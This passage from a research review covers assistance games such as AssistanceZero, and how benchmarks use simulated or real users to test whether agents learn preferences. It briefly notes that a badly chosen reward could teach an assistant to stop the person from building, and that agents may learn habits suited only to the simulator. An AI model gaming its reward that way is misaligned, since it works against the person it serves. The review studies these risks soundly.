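After each verdict, CRAFT multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted the verdict and by 0.05 if it didn't, then rescales the weights. In the glass of water example, "Not there" fits both the laptop rule and the edge rule, so if they start out equal, they stay equal. If these are the only two rules and the person accepts the glass in its original spot after the laptop has moved, the laptop rule's weight rises from 50% to 95%. A spot far from both the laptop and the edge would be safer, but both rules predict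 that the person would accept it, so the robot wouldn't learn which rule the person had in mind.

In simulated tests, this approach scored higher than using only memory of past corrections, on a measure that adds points for acceptable actions and subtracts them for mistakes and questions. It also asked fewer questions than language-model agents with lasting memory, but some of those agents made fewer wrong moves and succeeded more often after the requirements changed. An agent that relies on rules that have worked well before can be slow to detect that the person has stopped following them.

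## Assistance games, in which the goal is known only to the person

Most of the systems described so far have separate parts for asking questions, taking corrections and keeping notes. Their designers had to decide how heavily to penalize each question and how broadly to apply each correction. An assistance game treats all of this as one problem. A robot and a person receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Asking or watching is worthwhile for the robot only if it leads to more reward.

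*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trains a building assistant for Minecraft, defines the game by these parts:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in, such as which cup is in which cupboard.
- *A*<sup>H</sup> and *A*<sup>R</sup> are the actions available to the human and the robot.
- Θ is the set of goals the person might have. Only the person sees θ, the actual goal.
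- *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ) is the reward that both players receive for their actions in state *s*.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and the goal θ are drawn at random. At every step, the person and the robot both act, and the state changes. The person can use θ to choose actions, but the robot can use only what it has seen so far, including the person's actions.

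The meaning of θ depends on how long the game lasts. If a game covers one request, θ might be the cup the woman has in mind today. If the same θ holds for fifty requests, it is a lasting preference.

Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to two sources. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal and chooses actions to reduce the overall cost of reaching it. Only the goal is hidden from the assistant. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a similar game called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behaviour, usually assuming that they act as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version the person can also teach, so the woman might hold up the tea tin before she needs it because she knows the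 robot will draw a conclusion from it.

### Learning the reward first and acting later

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, credit Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) with showing that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better if it learns them while acting than if it learns them first and then acts.

One reason is that an assistant can't tell during a separate learning stage which facts will matter. It might ask the woman to rank four juices when there is no juice in the house. An assistant that learns while it works can reduce its uncertainty "where it matters for the decisions it needs to make", as *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) puts it.

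The robot can also do useful work before it knows the goal. Tea and coffee both need hot water, so it can fill the kettle now and find out later which the person wants. It should put off slicing the only apple until it is sure, because slicing can't be undone. What she does in the meantime is evidence of her goal, so if she gets out the teapot while the kettle boils, the robot no longer needs to ask which drink she wants.

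A designer could add each of these habits to a two-stage system by hand. In an assistance game they follow from the reward, as an invented example shows. The robot believes that the woman wants coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. The right drink earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and holding up the two tins so that she can point costs 0.1 because it interrupts her. Half the time, she gets out a coffee cup or the teapot while the water boils. The robot could follow any of three plans:

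- Boil the water and make coffee. This earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average.
- Hold up the tins immediately and make whatever she points to. This earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- Boil the water, watch her, and hold up the tins only if she has given nothing away. This earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

The third plan is the best, even though the robot gets a penalty for asking questions and no direct reward for it. The person has a reason to answer truthfully because she shares the robot's reward. If the robot were more than 95% sure of the drink, guessing would earn more than 0.9 on average, so it would stop asking.

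However, an incentive to ask does not guarantee that an agent will learn to ask, as the Ask-to-Act experiments showed. Calculating the best plan is also hard. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli prove that choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete even when all actions have predictable effects, so probably no efficient method works in every case. REVOIR avoids most of the calculation by looking one step ahead. To estimate a question's value, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the agent will act as soon as it hears the answer.

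### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues designed a game with about 10<sup>400</sup>. A person builds a house in a Minecraft-like world of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Either player can move, place a block or break one. A change that brings the building closer to the plan scores 1, and one that takes it further away scores −1.

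The assistant can help with some tasks while knowing little of the plan. For example, it can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but it has to know more before it adds decorations. If the assistant considers only the immediate reward, it should place a block only when it thinks the probability *p* that the block is correct is above one half, because the block earns 2*p* − 1 on average.

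Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so the clearest lesson was to stop building. The reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it noisy. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this could teach an assistant to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

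Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules for winning, but an assistant knows neither the goal nor what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero has to predict both:

1. The network reads the history of the game. It predicts which type of block belongs at each position, what the person will do next, which assistant actions look promising, and how much reward is still to come.
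2. The search tries out an assistant action and samples a human response from the predictions. It calculates the reward as an average over the predicted goals, then continues from the new state.
3. After many such games with a simulated person, training adjusts the network to match the real plans, the person's actual moves, the rewards, and the choices that the search favoured.

The table shows results on houses that the assistant had not seen in training. The first four rows use a simulated person that only imitates recorded players, and the other four use a better one that also plans ahead. "Actions" is the number of blocks the person placed or broke.

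| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitates | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitates | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitates | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitates and plans | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates and plans | Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
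| Imitates and plans | The same, then trained to copy an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitates and plans | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The two imitation-based assistants stand in for code-completion tools and for the first stage of training a chatbot. No assistant stands in for the later stage, in which people rate the chatbot's answers, because single moves, such as a step to the left, are hard to rate.

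AssistanceZero did just as well in the first test when it chose actions without the search, so its lead doesn't come from extra computation during the game. Memory mattered much more, because an assistant that can't remember what the person has just done has little evidence about the plan. Without the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next, the assistant's contribution fell from 25.2% to −0.6%, slightly more harm than good.

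In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of the copying assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human player at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several praised how it responded to correction. When they broke one or two blocks of something it had built wrong, it removed the rest.

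This is good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal from a person's actions, including corrections. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the researchers assigned each participant a house instead of letting them build what they liked, and each participant built with AssistanceZero only once. The assistant also couldn't ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the approach to language models by treating chat messages as actions, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging the result. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions because the reward would depend on the whole conversation.

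### What the 2026 theorems guarantee

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that a person and an assistant can learn to work together over repeated rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and learns what reward the pair received. They compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed joint strategy. Such a strategy has one rule for how the person signals each preference and another for how the assistant responds.

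The pair is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best strategy's reward. Over *T* rounds, their total shortfall from this level grows at most roughly like *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving that average can take 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree on a code before they start, the limit on the total shortfall falls to about √*T*, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

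A 63% guarantee can be weak. Suppose the woman wants coffee in 40% of rounds, tea in 30%, juice in 20% and water in 10%, but has only two gestures. With the best code, which uses the gestures for coffee and tea, the robot brings the right drink in 70% of rounds. The theorem guarantees 63% of that, or 44%, while a robot that ignores her and always brings coffee is right in 40%. In a game this small, a computer could check every code and find the best one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in large games no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share than 63% unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

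Preferences may change between rounds, but their order must be set before play begins. If an opponent can choose each preference in reaction to earlier rounds, the shortfall can grow in proportion to *T*. With three preferences and two gestures, the opponent can always pick a preference that the pair would communicate correctly at most half the time. A fixed code, chosen afterwards, would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. The shortfall is therefore at least a sixth of the rounds, or about eight in fifty.

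A woman who stops wanting tea because the robot keeps bringing it is reacting to earlier rounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. The result doesn't show that a robot can't learn from her, though, because she isn't searching for the pair's weakest point as the opponent does. A more practical limitation is that the person also has to follow an algorithm. She would have to work out good strategies for both players and then carry out the human's, which people are unlikely to do when they want a drink.

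### Dependence on the model of the person

A robot can learn from someone's actions only if it has some model of how goals lead to actions. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated people trained purely to maximise reward built faster than real people and predicted real people's moves badly. Assistants trained with these simulated people did worst when tested with other simulated people. The model they chose used only 18 recorded sessions with five people, and the resulting assistant helped 16 others. So a usable model doesn't necessarily need much data, at least when everyone is doing the same kind of task.

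In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two agents together instead of writing a model of the person. The "principal" knew which of two kinds of object to collect, the assistant didn't, and both received the same reward. In one experiment the assistant already knew the target half the time, and the principal received a small penalty for moving, so the principal had little reason to volunteer information. When the assistant didn't know the target, it learned to step into the principal's view, in effect asking a question. The principal answered by moving until it could see the object, then taking one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting.

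Ten people then took over the principal's role in a fruit-collecting game. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the original pair of agents averaged 4.6. In 12% of games, the assistant misinterpreted the person's behaviour and collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, teams of a person and the assistant did as well as the trained pair. The assistant had adapted to its training partner's way of signalling, so Woodward and colleagues suggest training it with many partners.

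People may also not yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out which options they like, and shows that ignoring this can be worse than giving no help. If the woman is working through a box of assorted teas, she may pick one today simply because she hasn't tried it.

### When the true goal is missing from the set

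The robot can be confident and wrong if Θ doesn't include what the person wants. Suppose it considers only coffee and tea, equally likely at first, and believes that people who want coffee reach for the milk 80% of the time and people who want tea 20% of the time. The woman wants cocoa. After she reaches for the milk three times, the odds favour coffee by 4³ = 64 to 1, and the robot is 98% sure. Under the rewards in the earlier example, it would no longer ask.

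A larger set of goals helps only if it includes the right kinds of goal. AssistanceZero can represent any arrangement of blocks, but it learned from a collection of houses, and the participants' houses came from the same collection. The study doesn't show how well it would help someone build a boat. A designer could add "something else" to the list of drinks, but the robot would still need some idea of how a person who wants something else behaves. Occasional open-ended questions seem a better safeguard, even when the robot calculates that they aren't worth asking.

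### Helping without inferring the goal

Another response is to stop guessing what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) trains an assistant to increase the person's "empowerment", which measures how strongly their present actions affect what happens later. Such a robot might clear the counter and put both tins within the woman's reach without learning that she prefers tea.

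Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. They assume that the person is more likely to choose better actions, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is unrealistic for a household, where far more people want a clean cup than a broken one.

The method was tested only with a simulated partner, in three layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, where it scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3. An assistant that inferred rewards scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and one that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. The reward-inferring assistant did about as well as the random one in two layouts and much worse in the third, so it was a weak competitor.

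The method can also work against someone who wants fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places. Similarly, if a woman locks the biscuit cupboard to stop herself from snacking, a kitchen robot might unlock it. To know that she wants it locked, the robot would have to learn something about her goals after all.

### A one-way benchmark as a game with one human move

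In an assistance game, an instruction is a move by the person, and in a one-way benchmark it is their last move. After that, *A*<sup>H</sup> contains only "do nothing", so what the person does no longer depends on θ. The robot can then learn about θ only from traces in the scene, such as six boxes of tea. In the example with the two tins, holding them up would still lower the reward by 0.1 but bring no reply. The robot's average reward would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, so it should make coffee without asking.

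A defender of these benchmarks could reply that someone who knows she has only one move should give a more specific instruction, such as "Fill the blue cup with tea". People might well learn to instruct a silent robot this way. But the woman would have to foresee every choice the robot might face, and from her desk she can't see that there are now two blue cups in the cupboard.

ALFRED uses the same goal test for every speaker, so once the agent has understood the instruction, usually only one value of θ is possible. Adding a chat window would give the person another turn, but they would still have no preferences to reveal.

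## Who plays the human

If a benchmark gives the person more than one turn, someone or something has to take those turns. Most designers use a program for practical reasons. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser for a simulated user in *PersonaCUABench*, with 3,330 runs in total. If a real person had spent ten minutes on each run, the study would have taken 555 hours, and every new model would add another 62. The language model that played the users and judged the results cost about $202 in total, or six cents per run, not counting the opening requests.

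People also make a test hard to repeat. Someone who has told one robot which cup she wants will have her answer ready for the next, and she may get bored after many trials. A fixed program starts every episode in the same condition, so laboratories can compare results years apart. A language model is less consistent because it may answer the same question differently each time.

Leaving people out can also make a comparison fairer, but the comparison then can't show how much a person's answers help. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that plans robot tasks in large buildings and can ask about unclear instructions. Its two competitors couldn't ask questions, so in the main comparison OntoPlan got the same automatic reply to every question: "Do not ask follow-up questions. Make reasonable assumptions and continue planning." OntoPlan succeeded in 89% of 150 ordinary tasks,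 and the better competitor in 27%.

The team also wrote ten ambiguous instructions, such as a request to bring "the book I was reading yesterday" to the speaker's room. OntoPlan reached the goal in one of the ten with the automatic reply and in eight when a person answered its questions. The competing systems reached it in none. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but OntoPlan's score with the automatic reply was clearly far below what it could do with unclear requests.

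### Answers that a program looks up

The simplest substitute for a person is an oracle, as in DialFRED and Ask-to-Act. Its answers are accurate and easy to generate, and they can teach an agent which fact or object to ask about. In these two benchmarks, though, the answers never concern a lasting preference.

A designer could fix this by giving the oracle a list of each user's tastes. PACT does something similar, since a robot that asks gets the simulated person's true intention or task. Such answers can teach a robot that a person has habits and that asking about them helps, but not what to do when someone shrugs, says "whatever's easiest" or gives an answer that turns out to be wrong.

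Recorded answers from people are a little more natural. *Alexa Arena* (Gao, Thattai and colleagues, 2023) presents a game-like household simulator with a dataset of more than 46,000 written instructions. Workers watched a robot do a task, wrote instructions for it, then picked questions from templates and answered them. Adding these questions and answers raised one model's success rate from 27.0% to 33.9%, but another's only from 18.4% to 19.0%. In the second model, the answers never reached the part that chooses between several objects of the same kind, so a robot told "the blue cup" would still have picked a cup without using the colour.

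### Language models with a persona

A language model can play someone with particular tastes and a manner of speaking. Li and colleagues created 44 personas, each with 37 attributes such as age, income and patience. The model receives a persona and a task from an existing benchmark. It rewrites the task in the persona's words, answers the agent's questions and rates the result. The agent sees only the conversation. Nine agents averaged 68.9% for task completion with the original wording and 44.1% with the personas' wording.

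The agents asked few questions when they had to find information. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of these runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8% and the other seven in less than 5%. When they had to do something, such as make a booking or send an email, the rates ranged from 2.8% for Grok 4.6 to 53.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated.

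The simulated users' answers also caused problems. Of these answers, 78% added details that were absent from the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas named 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. With the original wording, the agent didn't ask and passed.

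The prompt tells the model playing the user to answer as the person plausibly would when the task leaves something open, as real people do, so adding details isn't a fault in itself. But the scoring still follows the original task, so an agent that asks a question and respects an invented condition in the reply can lose points for doing what the user wanted. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question, its success rate on 36 complete instructions to do something fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. In all five tasks it newly failed, the simulated user had added a condition that wasn't in the task. An agent trained on such a test could learn not to ask questions.

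The personas were also inconsistent. About 11% of runs contained a statement that contradicted the persona's profile, most often when an expert who was supposed to want every detail asked for a brief answer. In another task, an older user wanted a fixed price confirmed before the agent sent a job offer. Two agents stopped without sending the offer, and the same persona rated one 5 out of 5 and the other 2. This is probably because the prompt contains both the persona's caution and the original task, which requires the agent to send the offer.

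Two human annotators rated a sample of the same results. Each matched the persona's rating exactly in about 37% of cases and came within one point in nearly 80%. The disagreement is only weak evidence against the simulation, because the annotators were also judging on someone else's behalf.

### Preferences that appear during a task

Most simulated users know from the start what they want and will accept nothing else. *ACCORD* (2026) simulates more complicated users in online shopping and travel booking. They may be flexible about a preference, or want something unavailable and have to settle for a second choice. They may also form a preference only when the agent mentions an option, as might a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of five models, scored 0.80 on ordinary unstated preferences but 0.23 on those the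 agent had to prompt by mentioning an option.

The simulated user causes some of these failures. According to a check by another language model, it revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the shopping cases and 75% of the travel cases where it should have. These omissions could explain much of the shortfall in travel, where the best score was 0.66, but not the shopping results, where no model scored above 0.30.

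A household robot needs the skill that *ACCORD* tests, because the woman at her desk may not think of mint tea until the robot tells her there is some. But the simulated user's prompt contains both the triggered preference and the second choice from the beginning, along with a rule for when to reveal the triggered preference. The agent therefore learns to uncover a hidden preference, which is easier to score than helping someone form one.

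### How varied simulated people are

Simulated users might be too alike, even if each one is believable. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people how a companion robot should behave in situations at home, such as when its owner is upset but busy working. The robot might, for example, offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. Seven language models answered the same questions under 16 personality descriptions. With the number of responses matched, people chose an average of 4.68 different behaviours per situation, compared with 2.06 to 3.46 for the models.

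An agent that can't ask questions would look better with simulated users than with real ones, because its best guess would suit more of the simulated users. In an average situation, the real people chose the most popular behaviour only 51.5% of the time.

The models were better at avoiding what people disliked than at identifying what an individual liked best. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol's 16 personalities vote on each situation. The winning behaviour was a given participant's first choice 41.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for a random pick, and the participant had marked it as inappropriate only 11.7% of the time. Simulated people may be good enough to teach a robot to avoid some inappropriate behaviour. The 16 personalities weren't modelled on the 100 participants, so simulations that match the participants more closely might do better.

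### Real people with assigned goals

Alexa Arena also lets real people talk to an agent while they watch it work. Amazon used it for a public contest, the Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge. For three weeks, ten teams could improve their agents using conversations from nine missions. In the fourth week, users tried the agents on five new missions. Gao and colleagues report results for five teams. The table compares the fourth week with an earlier kind of test, in which the agents followed recorded instructions.

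| Team | Success, recorded instructions | Success, live users | Live users' rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauchoAI | 36.5% | 66.7% | 4.33 |
| SEAGULL | 31.0% | 37.9% | 3.63 |
| EMMA | 30.6% | 56.1% | 4.28 |
| ScottyBot | 8.4% | 58.0% | 3.63 |
| SlugJARVIS | 3.7% | 55.6% | 3.90 |

SEAGULL came second with recorded instructions and last with live users, while SlugJARVIS went from failing nearly everything to succeeding more than half the time. The two tests used different missions, so the change isn't purely an effect of having live users. But the agents did better with live users even though those missions were longer and more complicated. A person who sees the robot go to the wrong room can rephrase the instruction, and after a few attempts learns what the robot can't do.

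Users gave ScottyBot and SEAGULL the same average rating, although ScottyBot succeeded 20 percentage points more often. Gao and colleagues report that users tended to prefer agents that gave clear feedback and were open about their limitations.

Live users can therefore teach an agent how people like to be served, but not much about what people want done, because the game displays the mission and its subgoals on the screen. The person who answered OntoPlan's questions was in a similar position, since each task in the test already had a fixed end state. A real person adds little evidence about which outcomes people prefer unless they are free to choose the outcome.

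### What a prompt assumes about preferences

Testing preference learning with a simulated user involves a circularity. The preference starts out as a sentence in a prompt, such as the rule in PAHF that Alex wants herbal tea when drowsy, and the agent scores well if it recovers the content of that sentence. A good score shows that the agent can extract information from a user who already has it in words. The designers had to assume that real preferences come in that form.

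A rule in a prompt stays the same until an experimenter rewrites it. When Xu and colleagues showed each participant one situation a second time, 56 people changed their first choice and 43 kept it. One repeated question isn't enough to tell whether the 56 had changed their minds, weren't paying attention or liked both options, but a robot that serves them would face the same difficulty.

Real preferences can also be hard to put into words. The woman may know that her tea is too strong without knowing how long it should have brewed. She may also tell the robot she doesn't mind coffee, out of politeness, and then let it go cold.

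Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 451 people replaced the simulated users of a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and they gave more complete information at the start. An agent that trains with users like these is given information that it would have to work to get in a home.

Agents can pick up habits that suit only the simulator, as some of Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistants did with their simulated builders. *ACCORD*'s user reveals ordinary hidden preferences only in reply to a direct question and doesn't volunteer several at once. So an agent could do well by asking about colour, then size, then material, which a real shopper would find tedious.

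### Checking the simulation against people

Defenders of simulated users can reply that simulation is only a first filter before expensive trials with people. An agent that can't learn that someone drinks tea from a user who always answers truthfully is unlikely to learn it from one who sometimes doesn't. This is a good argument for using simulation to catch gross failures, especially since a run costs only six cents.

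But a filter can also reject good agents, so it needs checking. GPT-6 Astra lost points because simulated users invented conditions. In the SimBot Challenge, a 10% cut-off on recorded instructions would have removed ScottyBot and SlugJARVIS, which both later beat SEAGULL with live users.

He and colleagues report such a check for the ten simulated people in PACT. These people run in Habitat 3.0, a simulator for household robots, and their movements come from human motion data. A language model generates each person's hourly intentions from a personality profile and earlier behaviour. The results of the check come from COOPERA, the earlier project from which PACT took its simulated people.

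| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A program identifies the simulated person from their intentions | 99.5% correct |
| A program identifies the simulated person from their tasks | 83.0% correct |
| Real people recognise the same simulated person across different behaviour | 76.4% correct |
| Real people match behaviour to a description of the person's traits | 71.2% correct |
| Similarity to a real person's daily intentions, with a matching profile | 0.81 |
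| The same, with a mismatched profile | 0.52 |
| The same, with no profile | 0.55 |

The similarity scores are the best evidence, because they compare the simulation with what real people intended to do over several days. A matching profile clearly helps. But the scores measure how close two descriptions are in meaning. "Make a cup of tea" is probably very close to "make a cup of coffee", so the score could be high even if the simulation got the drink wrong every day.

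The 99.5% is harder to interpret. It shows that the simulated people differ from one another, but they might be caricatures that differ more sharply than real people do. Running the same test on real people's intentions would help settle this.

PACT's main finding is that asking questions helps, but none of these tests covers conversation, so they don't show whether people would answer the robot as truthfully as the simulator does.

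A fuller check would need several things:

- The participants should choose their own goals and record them before the agent does anything. Otherwise the study only measures how well people pass on someone else's wishes.
- Each participant needs a simulated counterpart, built from information collected separately. Both should face the same questions and the same mistakes by the robot. The comparison should include how often they say they don't mind, answer wrongly or let a mistake pass.
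- The participants should return some days later and face some of the same choices. Without this, researchers can't tell an error in the simulation from a change in the person.
- Several agents should work with both the people and their counterparts, on the same tasks, to see whether the two rankings agree.

A benchmark's ranking of agents matters most, so a simulated user that is too polite and too talkative can still be useful if the agents that do best with it also do best with people. The SimBot results can't show whether they do, because the missions differed and the recorded test had no simulated user. A proper test would also need more than five agents, since with so few, one misranked agent can change the conclusion.
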